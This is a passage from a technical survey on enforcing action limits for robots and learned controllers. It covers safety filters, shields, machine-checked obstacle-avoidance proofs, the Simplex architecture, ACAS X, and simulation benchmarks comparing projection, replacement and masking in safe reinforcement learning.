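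Eide and Holt also call capability invariant and permission dependent on context. Calling capability invariant is too simple, since water on the floor reduced the robot's braking by three quarters. It is better to distinguish the two by what can change them. Capability changes with the floor, the load and the wear on the brakes, regardless of what anyone decides. Permission can change without any physical change to the robot or the building, for instance when the site manager reclassifies the room.

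Permission can still depend on evidence of capability. For one illustrative level of autonomy, Eide and Holt propose requiring at least 400 supervised hours at the site before a robot gets full authorisation, and suspending that authorisation if its performance later falls short. They do not test whether these numbers are right.

### How the two kinds of limit differ

| | Physics-based limit | Discrete limit |
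|---|---|---|
| Source | a model of motion, braking and sensor error | a decision, or a judgement about a hazard |
| Information needed | clearance, speed, available braking, error bound | the current zone or condition |
| Behaviour between states | changes smoothly | stays constant, then jumps |
| Typical failure | a wrong number, such as the braking on a wet floor | a missing rule, or the wrong current state |
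| Cost of checking | a proof about the model and measurements of the machine | reading every row, which gets harder as conditions multiply |
| Who can read and change it | a control engineer | the people who run the site, while the list is short |

The jumps matter because sensors are noisy. If the measured clearance fluctuates between 2.9 and 3.1 metres, the zone table switches the limit between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, and the robot brakes and accelerates repeatedly. The formula's limit changes by only 0.11 metres per second over the same range. A state machine could prevent the switching by raising the limit only once the clearance exceeds 3.3 metres.

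*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a compromise for robot arms that work near people. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field, where the arm must stop, and an outer warning field. The arm's speed rises linearly from zero at the inner boundary to normal at the outer one. With boundaries at 1 and 3 metres and a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the warehouse robot could drive at 0.75 metres per second when the crate is 2 metres away. The gradual rise removes the jump, but the rule still has no term for braking, so it also fails on the wet floor near the 3-metre line.

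A discrete limit is easy to change if the rules are separate from the controller. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules in their own layer, with a profile for each environment. An action that the robot may take freely in simulation can then require approval where people are present, without retraining the network.

Long lists lose this advantage. One example is TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large airliners must carry. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes its logic as a large collection of if-then rules applied to straight-line projections of each aircraft's path. Changing one rule can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. For its successor, ACAS X, a computer calculates a table from a model of how aircraft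 move, and updating the system means uploading a new table.

That table is easy to replace but too large to read through. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), the version for unmanned aircraft uses seven state variables, including the previous advisory, and five possible advisories. If each of the other six variables had only ten values, the table would have 25 million entries.

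A rule written in plain language is readable and seems easy to change, but a learned filter may only partly enforce it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests a filter that receives its rule as a sentence naming an object to avoid. In a grabbing task, the robot touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs, compared with 74% for a harmless one. In a wiping task, the figures were 38% and 56%.

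### Refusing a command to a moving machine

Qin and colleagues argue that enforcement differs between software and machines. In software, they write, a blocked message has "no physical residue". Blocking an email leaves everything as it was, but if a filter blocks a drive command while the warehouse robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second, the robot is still moving.

A rule about where the robot may go also needs the braking calculation. If the filter began braking only when the robot reached the doorway of the sterile room, the robot would roll 0.75 metres inside on a dry floor and 2.1 metres on a wet one. The filter therefore has to treat the doorway as a wall and brake early enough to stop before it.

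Withholding a command also affects a moving robot, which may coast, brake or keep its last speed, depending on how its builders configured it. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) defines a filter that cannot block, delay or suppress an output and must produce a corrected one immediately. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) covers rules that mix discrete states with continuous conditions, and it lets the filter delay or suppress outputs or insert its own between two steps of the program. For the robot, the most useful of these options is inserting a brake command. Gao and colleagues give each batch of commands an expiry time. After that time, the filter withholds the batch and a fallback takes over, unless a new check approves the batch.

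Refusing an action is enough only when it is safe for nothing further to happen, and both software and machines have cases where it is not. It is safe for most unsent messages and for a parked robot that is refused a drive command. A moving robot, however, needs a substitute action within a fraction of a second, and refusing the second half of a bank transfer after the money has left one account leaves a problem that somebody has to fix.

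### Tables that come from physics

The zone table at the start of this section was a guess that turned out to be safe on a dry floor. A designer can instead derive a table from the formula. Divide the states into cells and allow an action in a cell c only if it is permissible in every state in the cell:

A_table(c) = { u : u ∈ A(s) for every s in c }.

This is the robust rule for uncertain measurements, with the cell replacing the set of possible states. For the warehouse robot, the worst state in a cell is the one with the smallest clearance. On a dry floor, the derived table therefore allows 0.93 metres per second at clearances from 1 to 3 metres and 2.46 above 3 metres. The table is as sound as the formula, but its speed limit is lower than the formula's at all but the smallest clearance in each row. Adding a boundary at 2 metres would raise the limit between 2 and 3 metres to 1.83.

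For most machines, nobody knows in advance which state in a cell is the worst. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) pick sample states systematically, simulate what happens from each, and build a shield from the results. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) automate the process and compress the table into a decision tree. Sampling can miss the worst state, so the table is approximate and not guaranteed to be sound. Cell size also matters, because small cells can make the table too large to compute, while large ones can make the model so imprecise that the computer finds no safe strategy (*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, 2024).

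ACAS X also uses a grid, but to choose the manoeuvre with the best expected result. Katz and colleagues explain that the calculation assigns a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to alerts. It can therefore accept a small risk of collision to avoid a false alarm, which a strict limit would not allow.

### One theory for both

*Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers continuous and finite systems with a single method. Its *action governor* is a safety filter that relies on a backup controller. In the warehouse, the backup controller could drive the robot to a chosen parking point p and hold it there.

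The designer first calculates a set Π of pairs (s, p). For each pair, if the backup controller takes over in state s and heads for p, it never violates a constraint, whatever disturbance w occurs within the assumed range, and the run later returns to Π. This eventual return, called *returnability*, is a weaker requirement than staying in the set at every step, so suitable sets are easier to find.

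During operation, the governor takes the controller's proposal u₁ and looks for the nearest action u that satisfies

(s, u) ∈ C and f(s, u, w) ∈ Π_s for every possible w,

where C contains the state-action pairs that the constraints allow, f gives the next state, and Π_s contains every state that appears in Π with some parking point. If no such action exists, the backup controller takes over. Fang and colleagues prove that a machine that starts with an acceptable action never violates its constraints. The last accepted action always leads to a state from which the backup controller is safe, so it can run for as long as necessary.

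Only the calculation of Π depends on the kind of system. For linear systems, the designer can use an established method from control theory that describes the set with inequalities. For finite systems, a program starts from pairs that are already known to be safe, such as standing still at a permitted point. It adds a pair if the pair meets the constraints and every possible next step under the backup controller leads to a pair already in the set. Shield synthesis works in the other direction, removing states until no more need to be removed. If the computer runs out of time, the shield may still contain unsafe states, whereas every pair the governor's program has added is safe.

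Fang and colleagues tried both methods on a simulated object with limits on its position, speed and command. The two sets nearly matched. They differed mainly because the finite version rounds each next state to the nearest grid point. Rounding can replace an unsafe state with a safe one, so the proof holds for the grid but only approximately for the object. A strict version would have to check every state in each cell.

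The two kinds of limit differ in what justifies them. Measurements can show that a braking limit is wrong, but only someone with authority over a sterile room can decide whether the robot may enter it. The mathematics of enforcement doesn't distinguish the two kinds, because the constraint set C can represent either a crate or a sterile room. The form of the limit doesn't distinguish them either, since a table can also be derived from physics.

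### Combining limits

The robot may take only the actions that every limit permits:

A(s) = A_phys(s) ∩ A_perm(s).

Speed limits are simple to combine because the lowest one applies. *Speed Maps* layers limits around people on top of the fixed zones. Rules about objects can be added to the same calculation once they are expressed as shapes. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to identify which positions are unsafe for the object a robot arm is holding. If the model's output is that a cup of water must not pass above a laptop, the program extends the laptop's outline upwards beyond the arm's reach and turns the resulting region into a control barrier function. If the output calls for caution, the safety filter reduces how quickly the arm may approach the region. In trials, a filter with only geometric limits broke the combined rules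 in up to 65% of time steps, while the full filter never broke them.

Two limits that each work alone can fail when they are intersected, because each may depend on an action that the other forbids. The robot's unstable load restricts it to braking at 0.8 metres per second squared, but suppose the speed formula still assumes 1.6. At a measured clearance of 1 metre, the robot may then drive at 0.93 metres per second. At that speed it must brake harder than its load allows, and if it obeys the braking limit, it can hit the crate at about 0.33 metres per second. Using 0.8 in the formula lowers the speed limit to 0.72 metres per second.

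*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) states the general condition that at every state in the shared set, at least one available command must satisfy all the limits. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) describes this condition as difficult to check in general. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that such a command always exists under certain conditions, but the proof assumes commands can be as large as necessary, so the conflict between the crate and the load would not appear.

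Conflicts between limits can be rare. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), two limits on a small drone can conflict only when its thrust lines up exactly with the direction of an obstacle, and the drone can leave that position at once. With several robots, conflicts may come from how they share the work of avoiding each other. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) presents a test that identifies whether a conflict calls for different filter settings, stronger motors or a new division of that work. In some states, stronger motors would not help. The method has not yet been run on real robots.

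### When no action satisfies every limit

Some conflicts remain however carefully the designer combines the limits. Suppose a person steps out in front of the warehouse robot, too close for it to stop, and the only free space is through the open door of the sterile room. The robot may not hit the person or enter the room, so no action is allowed and A(s) is empty.

Most people would send the robot into the room, which requires ranking the rules. *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* (2023) does this for four-legged robots with two contradictory conditions, strictly enforcing the more critical one and relaxing the other. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies the same idea to a longer list of rules. Its program drops rules, starting with the lowest priority, until it finds a path. In one simulated scene with parked cars and pedestrians, no path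 satisfied every rule, but the program found one by giving up the minimum speed.

Brunke and colleagues instead penalize tilting the cup, much as a slack variable does. This has the same drawback as penalties in training.

When several aircraft are close, ACAS X judges each manoeuvre by its worst result against any one intruder, then picks the manoeuvre whose worst result is best. If two intruders are equally close on the left and right, turning either way may be equally bad, and the system recommends no turn. It also gives no advisory in the last moments before a collision that neither climbing nor descending could prevent.

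Many filters end with a fixed fallback. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four responses to a forbidden movement: holding still, retreating from the hazard, trying a list of alternatives, and projecting the command to a nearby safe one. If projection finds nothing, the arm holds still. That suits a slow arm, but a robot at full speed cannot do this. In the fallback Eide and Holt propose, the robot secures what it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies a person and waits. This would work for a robot stuck at the sterile room's door, but it is far too slow when a person is half a metre ahead.

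Ranking also creates a loophole. If the filter opens the sterile room whenever the alternative is a collision, a learned controller rewarded for speed could learn to drive fast towards people to get a short cut. The speed limit should prevent this by keeping the robot slow enough to stop wherever someone might appear. A designer can also withhold the reward whenever the filter relaxes a rule, and have a person review the event. The ranking is a matter of permission. A physical model can predict how hard the robot would hit someone, but the site's operators have to decide that a contaminated room is the lesser harm, and they might decide differently if a patient were undergoing surgery inside.

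## Machine-checked proofs of action limits

Most of the proofs in the previous sections were written by hand, which makes it easy to overlook a missing case. Mitsch and colleagues describe one that arises when calculating how much room a robot needs. If the formula assumes that the robot holds its chosen acceleration until the next control decision and then brakes fully, it can be wrong when the robot stops before that decision. Suppose the warehouse robot makes one decision per second, is moving at 0.4 metres per second, and chooses to brake at 1.2 metres per second squared. It stops after a third of a second, having travelled 6.7 centimetres. But the formula applies the braking for the full second, as if the robot were rolling backwards after it stopped, and gives a required distance of zero.

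This formula is false, so a theorem prover would not accept a proof of it. Mitsch and colleagues use a separate formula for a robot that stops before its next decision.

A *model checker* searches a model's reachable states for one that violates a requirement. It needs less human help than a theorem prover, but its search grows with the number of states. A theorem prover can treat speed and braking strength as symbols, so one proof can cover all their values.

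### The robot and its motion in one program

Mitsch and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to verify obstacle avoidance for ground robots. They describe the robot and its surroundings as a *hybrid program*, which combines separate decisions with continuous motion:

(control; motion)*

The semicolon means "and then", and the star means any number of repetitions. In the control part, the robot may always brake fully, and it may stay still if it is already stationary. It may accelerate along a new arc only if it passes a distance test. In the motion part, its position and speed follow differential equations until the next decision, at most τ seconds later.

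The program doesn't specify which permitted option the robot takes, so the proof has to hold for all of them. It therefore applies to a learned controller as well as to the dynamic window approach. The statement to prove is

start → [(control; motion)*] safe,

where the square brackets mean "after every possible run". For stationary obstacles, "safe" means that the distance to every obstacle is greater than zero.

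The proof also needs an invariant, a condition that stays true through every repetition. Mitsch and colleagues supplied D > v²/(2a), where D is the distance to the obstacle. This condition defines the control-invariant set C from the theory of braking, without the reserve. KeYmaera checked that the condition holds at the start, that each repetition preserves it, and that it implies safety. It carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically.

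In the notation used earlier, with c for the robot's maximum acceleration, the distance test is

D > v²/(2a) + (c/a + 1)(cτ²/2 + τv).

The first term is the braking distance from the present speed. The rest is the distance the robot travels while accelerating for τ seconds, plus the extra braking distance this adds. With a = 1.6, c = 0.8 and τ = 0.25, the warehouse robot needs 0.94 metres at 1.2 metres per second.

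### Moving people, position errors and weak brakes

Someone could walk into a parked robot, so Mitsch and colleagues prove *passive safety*, which means that the robot never touches an obstacle while it is moving. If obstacles move at up to v_o, the test becomes

D > v²/(2a) + v_o·v/a + (c/a + 1)(cτ²/2 + τ(v + v_o)).

The additional terms are the distance an obstacle can cover before the robot has stopped.

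A passively safe robot might still stop in front of someone who has no time to react. *Passive friendly safety* adds the distance the other party needs to react and stop. *Passive orientation safety* is for robots that cannot see in every direction. The robot must be able to stop within the area it can see, but it is not responsible for obstacles that come from outside that area.

If the robot's measured position can be off by up to ε, the required distance grows by ε. For weak brakes, the proof assumes the worst case, where the robot accelerates at full strength on a good floor and then has to brake on a slippery one. If the brakes may deliver only a fraction k of the commanded deceleration, ka replaces a everywhere in the formula.

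The table applies these conditions to the warehouse robot. The person walks at up to 1 metre per second. In the last row, the person takes half a second to react and slows down at 2 metres per second squared.

| Situation | Distance needed at 1.2 m/s | Highest speed at which the robot may accelerate with 3 m clear |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary crate | 0.94 m | 2.54 m/s |
| Walking person | 2.06 m | 1.69 m/s |
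| Walking person, position error of 0.3 m | 2.36 m | 1.54 m/s |
| Walking person, half braking | 3.55 m | 1.02 m/s |
| Walking person, with room to stop | 2.81 m | 1.31 m/s |

Halving the braking adds much more to the required separation distance than the position error does, because the robot also takes longer to stop and the person keeps walking during that time.

In the simplest version of the program, a moving robot that fails the test must brake fully. A refined version tests the acceleration the controller proposes, so the robot may hold its speed or brake gently if that is safe. The proofs are still conservative, partly because Mitsch and colleagues simplify the arithmetic by measuring distance along whichever of two fixed axes gives the larger value. A crate that lies diagonally between the axes may therefore have to be 41% farther away than necessary.

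A robot that never moves would pass all these tests, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove that a safe robot can reach a waypoint. The zone in which it has to stop must be longer than vτ + v²/(2a), where v is the approach speed. For the warehouse robot at 0.4 metres per second, this minimum is 15 centimetres. They also prove that the robot can cross an intersection if crossing traffic never falls below a minimum speed. Otherwise another vehicle could park in the intersection and block it forever.

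### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the robot makes a new decision at least once every τ seconds. If the warehouse robot's computer once takes 0.5 seconds to decide instead of 0.25, the robot travels an extra 0.3 metres at 1.2 metres per second, which is more than its reserve.

A proof about a hybrid program also doesn't establish that the robot's software implements it. Mitsch and colleagues point to earlier work that used another theorem prover, Isabelle, to verify that a C program implements the dynamic window algorithm. In that work, the argument about the robot's motion was only on paper and not machine-checked, so the two results complement each other.

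People can also make errors when they copy numbers out of a verified model. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with acceleration and braking of 1 metre per second squared and a decision every 0.05 seconds, Mitsch and colleagues list a minimum distance of 0.61 metres from obstacles that move at 1 metre per second, the same figure they give for stationary obstacles. Their verified formula gives 1.70 metres, so an engineer who used the listed value would leave the robot far too little room.

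*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises methods that combine learning with formal guarantees because they learn only from hand-defined state variables. A proof about distance and speed applies to a robot with a camera only if the robot can estimate both accurately enough from the images.

### Two monitors from one proof

Engineers can check some of these assumptions while the machine is running. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) develops justified speculative control, a method for learning controllers that uses two monitors derived automatically from the verified model.

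The *controller monitor* takes the current state and a proposed action, and returns "true" if the verified control program permits the action. The *model monitor* takes the previous state, the last action and the current state, and returns "true" if the change is consistent with the model. For example, if the warehouse robot brakes fully from 1.2 metres per second for a quarter of a second, the model predicts a speed of 0.8 metres per second. If the robot measures 1.0, the model monitor returns "false".

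At each step, the program runs the model monitor. If it returns "true", the learning program chooses among the actions that the controller monitor permits. Fulton and Platzer prove that this keeps the machine safe throughout training with any learning method, provided that the model describes the environment accurately and the learning program observes the complete state.

They tested the method on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting or losing track of it. They trained each controller for up to 100,000 steps and then started it from 12,848 different states. The controller trained with the monitors never crashed, while one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning crashed from more than 10,400 of the starting states. But after the longest training, the monitored controller followed the lead car properly from only 473 states, or 3.7%, and fell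 too far behind from the rest. Ordinary training did even worse, with 72 successes, so the monitors didn't cause the poor driving.

### When the machine leaves the model

If the model monitor returns "false", the basic version of justified speculative control lets the learning program choose any action. Fulton and Platzer reason that the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the permitted actions. This default is risky for the warehouse robot. If its brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the program is still allowed to accelerate towards the crate. Mitsch and colleagues instead suggest a fail-safe action such as stopping, which seems better for most ground robots. Free choice makes more sense where no such action exists.

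A second version rewards the controller for returning to states that the model describes. Fulton and Platzer compared it with the basic version by randomly shifting the simulated car's position. When the probability of a shift was 5%, the basic version crashed from three starting states and the second version from two. At 50%, they crashed from 41 and 34 respectively. These differences are too small to show that the second version is reliably better.

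Both responses can come too late, because the model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. In the earlier example of oil on the floor, the monitor cannot detect the loss of grip until the robot brakes. By then the robot is already braking as hard as it can, and it still hits the crate.

*Conformance checking* can find such deviations before deployment. Engineers record the machine's behaviour and test whether the model could have produced it. For example, they might model the robot's full braking as a deceleration between 1.2 and 1.8 metres per second squared. If the robot brakes fully from 1.2 metres per second for a quarter of a second, its final speed should then be between 0.75 and 0.9 metres per second. A single reliable recording outside this range shows that the model is wrong. Recordings inside it support the model only for the conditions in which the engineers made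 them, so a week of tests on a dry floor doesn't justify using the model on a wet one.

### Limits that relax as evidence accumulates

A robot that must assume the worst about its brakes may keep driving more slowly than necessary. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes action limits that relax as the machine learns about its own dynamics. In one example, a train must stop before a given point on the track. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants.

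The verified controller uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, which together give the weakest braking the train could have. The train measures its acceleration repeatedly, and a statistical procedure uses the measurements to tighten the bounds. The safety proof covers every valid pair of bounds, so changing the bounds doesn't require a new proof. Because the measurements contain random noise, the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

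For the warehouse robot, suppose φ is zero and the initial lower bound on θ is 0.5. The robot's deceleration is then at least 0.8 metres per second squared. With 3 metres clear and the usual delay and reserve, its speed limit is 1.93 metres per second. If measurements raise the lower bound to 0.9, the limit rises to 2.50 metres per second.

Feng and colleagues require that new information never turns a safe state into an unsafe one, so the bounds in this example can only tighten. That is reasonable if θ is truly constant, but if the robot measures its brakes on a dry floor and someone later spills water, θ falls and the old bound is wrong. Feng and colleagues handle some variation with a second model, in which the slope of the track changes with position at no more than a known rate. The bound from an earlier measurement then loosens as the train moves away from where it took the measurement.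 A puddle with a sharp edge would violate the assumed limit on the rate of change too.

### Verifying only the switch and the backup

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs an unverified controller with a simple, verified backup. A switch leaves the unverified controller in charge as long as the backup could still keep the machine safe, and otherwise hands control to the backup. Engineers have to verify the backup and the switch but not the learned controller.

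If the warehouse robot's backup is full braking, the switch applies the same test as the earlier filter built on the set C. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a different backup, and engineers have to prove that this backup is safe from every state in which it might take over.

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft systems that contain complex functions, uses the same arrangement under the name *run-time assurance*. Fulton and Platzer see an advantage in their own method because it carries over the proof about a verified controller as well as the controller. The proof matters because a backup controller that has worked well for years may never have taken over in the most dangerous states.

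### Checking the advisories of ACAS X

The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X already had a table of actions. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) investigated whether the table's entries were safe. They modelled the advisories as discrete decisions and the flight of the two aircraft as continuous motion. They then worked out the positions in which each advisory is safe and verified the result with a theorem prover.

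Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and need 30 metres of vertical separation when they meet. One receives an advisory to climb at 7.6 metres per second and can accelerate upward at 2.45 metres per second squared, so it needs about 5.5 seconds to gain 30 metres. If the pilot responds at once, the advisory is safe when the aircraft are 10 seconds from meeting, but not when they are five seconds away. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, the aircraft needs about 10.5 seconds, so the advisory is unsafe in both cases.

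When Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe positions with the advisories of the version of ACAS X then under development, they found cases where the system gave an advisory that their theorem did not allow. Such a conflict would not necessarily lead to a collision, because the other aircraft may not fly the worst possible path, and a later advisory to climb faster may still prevent one. But each conflict gives the designers a specific entry to examine, which random simulation might never have reached.

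### A verified rule on a simulated highway

A model checker can prove that a safety filter follows its rules without proving that the rules prevent collisions. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues built such a filter for a 2025 case study, as a state machine that can replace a learned driving agent's actions. The filter commands the car to slow down if the distance to the car ahead is at or below the safe distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and to speed up if the distance is much larger. In between, it passes the agent's choice through.

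The model checker proved that each of these conditions leads to the right command. The proof does not cover whether the command keeps the car safe, because that depends on the car's brakes, the traffic and what the car can observe. Bombarda and colleagues tested safety in simulation, with 50 runs of up to 100 simulated seconds for each of 24 configurations. There were 210 crashes in 400 runs without the filter and one in 800 runs with it. This comparison makes the filter look somewhat more effective than it is, because 200 of the 210 crashes came from an agent that had been rewarded during training for crashing. The ordinary agent crashed in 10 of its 200 runs without the filter and in none of its 400 runs with it.

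The one crash with the filter exposed an assumption that the model checker had not tested. The car could observe only the four closest vehicles ahead across all lanes, so the nearest vehicle in its own lane came into view only after the car had overtaken another one. The filter acted once per second and responded too late. Bombarda and colleagues found no crashes when it acted twice per second. The filter also treats the lane to the right as free if the car would see no vehicle ahead after moving into it. This rule ignores vehicles approaching from behind, which could matter in real traffic.

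The most cautious version of the filter always treated the car as travelling at top speed and the vehicle ahead as stationary. With this filter and the ordinary agent, the car covered an average of 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with 970 metres without a filter. The filter braked until the vehicle ahead was out of sight and then stopped intervening, after which the agent itself slowed the car to a halt.

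### Building the limit into the network

All of these methods leave the learned controller unverified. In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) instead train a network so that one of its limits is easy to check. They place a buffer region next to the forbidden states and force the network's output to be *affine* there, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Throughout the buffer, the controller must not push the machine towards the forbidden states.

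Suppose the warehouse robot must never exceed 1.5 metres per second, and the buffer covers speeds from 1.3 to 1.5 at clearances from 2 to 10 metres. The network outputs an acceleration. An affine function on a rectangle takes its largest value at a corner, so only the four corner values need checking. If these are −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4 metres per second squared, the network commands the robot to slow down at every point in the buffer. The real robot's response may not be perfectly affine, so the designer also needs a margin. Bouvier and colleagues base this margin on a numerical estimate of how far the machine's behaviour departs from an affine function.

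The finished controller needs no separate filter and no extra computation during operation. But the guarantee holds only if training produces a controller with this property and if the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Bouvier and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on an inverted pendulum and a robot arm. The method covers only limits on quantities that the command changes directly. For example, if a robot's network outputs accelerations, the method can limit the robot's speed but not its distance from a crate.

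Learned barrier functions need a similar check before anyone can rely on them. A verifier has to show that in every state where the filter might operate, not just those in the training data, some available command satisfies the barrier condition. Bouvier and colleagues point out that some methods learn these functions from violations, which become rare as the controller improves. The network then has few examples from which to correct its remaining errors.

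For common types of network, a program can divide the inputs into regions within which the network is affine, and check each region separately. There can be very many regions, and the machine's own motion is usually not affine, so the check is much harder than comparing four corners. It also has to be repeated whenever the network changes. Fulton and Platzer add that verifying a finished network suits cases where mistakes during training do no harm, such as training in simulation. A robot that continues to learn in the warehouse needs a limit that holds while the network is changing.

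## Simulation experiments with learning controllers

A network trained with a filter in place learns only from what the filter lets through. Replacement, projection and masking are equally safe as long as the set of permissible actions is correct, but the choice between them affects how well the controller learns its task. Researchers have mostly compared them in simulation, where they can train the same controller many times and collisions do no damage.

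### One proposal and five corrections

Suppose engineers fit the warehouse robot with stronger motors and brakes, so that its network can output any acceleration from −3 to 2 metres per second squared. The robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second and the crate is 1.44 metres away. With α = 1 and no delay, the barrier condition permits accelerations from −3 to −0.5, but the network outputs 1.

For a proposal a, *replacement* gives

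a_exec = a if a ∈ A(s), and ψ(s) otherwise.

The function ψ can return a fixed fallback, such as full braking, which gives −3, or a random action from A(s), which gives −1.75 on average.

*Projection* gives

a_exec = the a′ in A(s) that minimises ‖a′ − a‖.

The nearest permissible value to 1 is −0.5.

For a finite list of actions, *masking* sets the probability of each forbidden one to zero and rescales the rest:

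π_m(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s) for a in A(s), where the sum runs over all a′ in A(s).

If the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to accelerating, 0.3 to gentle braking and 0.1 to full braking, forbidding acceleration raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25.

A continuous range has infinitely many actions, so it needs another kind of mask. Krasowski and colleagues shrink the full range onto the permitted one. In the example, the permitted range is half as wide, so a proposal 4 above the bottom of the full range ends up 2 above the bottom of the permitted one, at −1. (They define this mask for ranges with the same centre, which these two don't have, but the formula still gives a permissible value.)

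Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, propose a *ray mask*, which pulls each proposal towards the centre c of the permissible set:

a_exec = c + (λ_perm/λ_full)(a − c).

λ_perm and λ_full are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edges of the permissible set and the full range. The centre c is −1.75, λ_perm is 1.25, λ_full is 3.75, and a − c is 2.75, so the result is −1.75 + 2.75/3, or about −0.83.

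| Method | Acceleration that takes effect |
|---|---|
| Replacement by full braking | −3 |
| Random replacement | any value from −3 to −0.5 |
| Projection | −0.5 |
| Shrinking the range | −1 |
| Ray mask | −0.83 |

Both continuous masks also change proposals that were already permissible. The ray mask turns −0.5 into −1.33, and the network has to output 2 to get −0.5. The same output therefore produces different commands at different distances from the crate. The network can learn to compensate for this only if its inputs are enough to determine the permitted range.

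### What the controller gets to try

During training, many controllers output a probability distribution and draw their actions from it. If the distribution is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 31% of the proposed actions fall in the permitted range.

Projection changes the other 69% to exactly −0.5, so the robot tries that value far more often than any other. A full-braking fallback changes them to −3. Random replacement spreads them evenly over the permitted range, which encourages the controller to explore but makes less use of what it has learned. Shrinking the range keeps the shape of the distribution but gives it a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

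Another drawback of projection is that an action on the edge of the permissible set often leads to a state with few permissible actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave the controller with almost no choice.

### What the controller learns from

After each step, the training program records the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and uses these records to adjust the network. As with a shield, the designer must decide how to record an action that the filter has changed. With projection, the options in the example are:

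| Type of record | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | what −0.5 earned |
| With penalty | 1 | what −0.5 earned, minus a penalty |
| Executed action | −0.5 | what −0.5 earned |
| Both | 1 and −0.5 | with the penalty for 1, without it for −0.5 |

Naive records store the network's output before projection. But projection turns 0, 1 and 2 all into −0.5, so all three earn the same reward, and the rewards don't train the network to output one rather than another. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction solves this, because an output of 2 is then penalized more than an output of 1.

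Recording the executed action correctly describes what the robot did, but it doesn't suit *on-policy* algorithms, which assume that the current network chose the recorded actions. Here the filter chose −0.5. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from actions that came from other sources.

With a mask over a finite list, the network's choice and the executed action are always the same. Some algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a) for every action and update it using the best action in the next state. The mask has to apply there too, so that the update aims for

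r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with a′ restricted to A(s′),

where γ is the weight of future rewards. Suppose accelerating has an estimated value of 10 in the next state but is forbidden, and the best permitted action has a value of 6. Without the mask, the program would count on a future that the filter will never allow.

### The 2023 benchmark

In 2023, Krasowski and colleagues compared all three methods on two standard control tasks. The first was balancing an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables and one command. The second was stabilising a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that could move and tilt only in a vertical plane. The quadrotor had six state variables and two commands, and was subject to random disturbances.

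The experiments used five learning algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN, and a discrete and a continuous version of PPO. Each training run was repeated with ten random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. Every restriction used the same control-invariant set. The replacement method in the main comparison drew random safe actions.

No restricted controller violated a limit. The unrestricted controllers violated limits throughout training, even after their performance had levelled off. The proof already implied that the restricted controllers would stay within the limits, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implemented the method correctly.

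On the quadrotor, replacement gave the highest average reward and changed fewer actions than projection did. Adding a penalty whenever the filter intervened raised the reward and reduced the number of interventions for both methods. Controllers trained with the penalty outperformed the average unrestricted controller. Recording the executed action helped projection but made replacement worse, most obviously with PPO, which is on-policy.

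Krasowski and colleagues found replacement the easiest method to build for continuous commands. Small rounding errors sometimes left the projection problem without a solution, so projection also needed a fallback. They recommend projection mainly to designers who already have a barrier function or a predictive filter. In an energy-management study they mention, a fixed fallback performed better than random replacement, so the best substitute seems to depend on the task.

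### A safety layer learned from data

The benchmark relied on a known model of each machine. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) instead learned the relevant part of the model from data. Their method was intended for systems such as data-centre cooling, where operators have plenty of records but no simple equations.

For each quantity c that must stay below a limit C, they train a small network g to predict the effect of an action over one step:

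c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a.

A *safety layer* then projects the controller's action onto those that should keep c below C. If no more than one limit forces a correction at a time, the solution is

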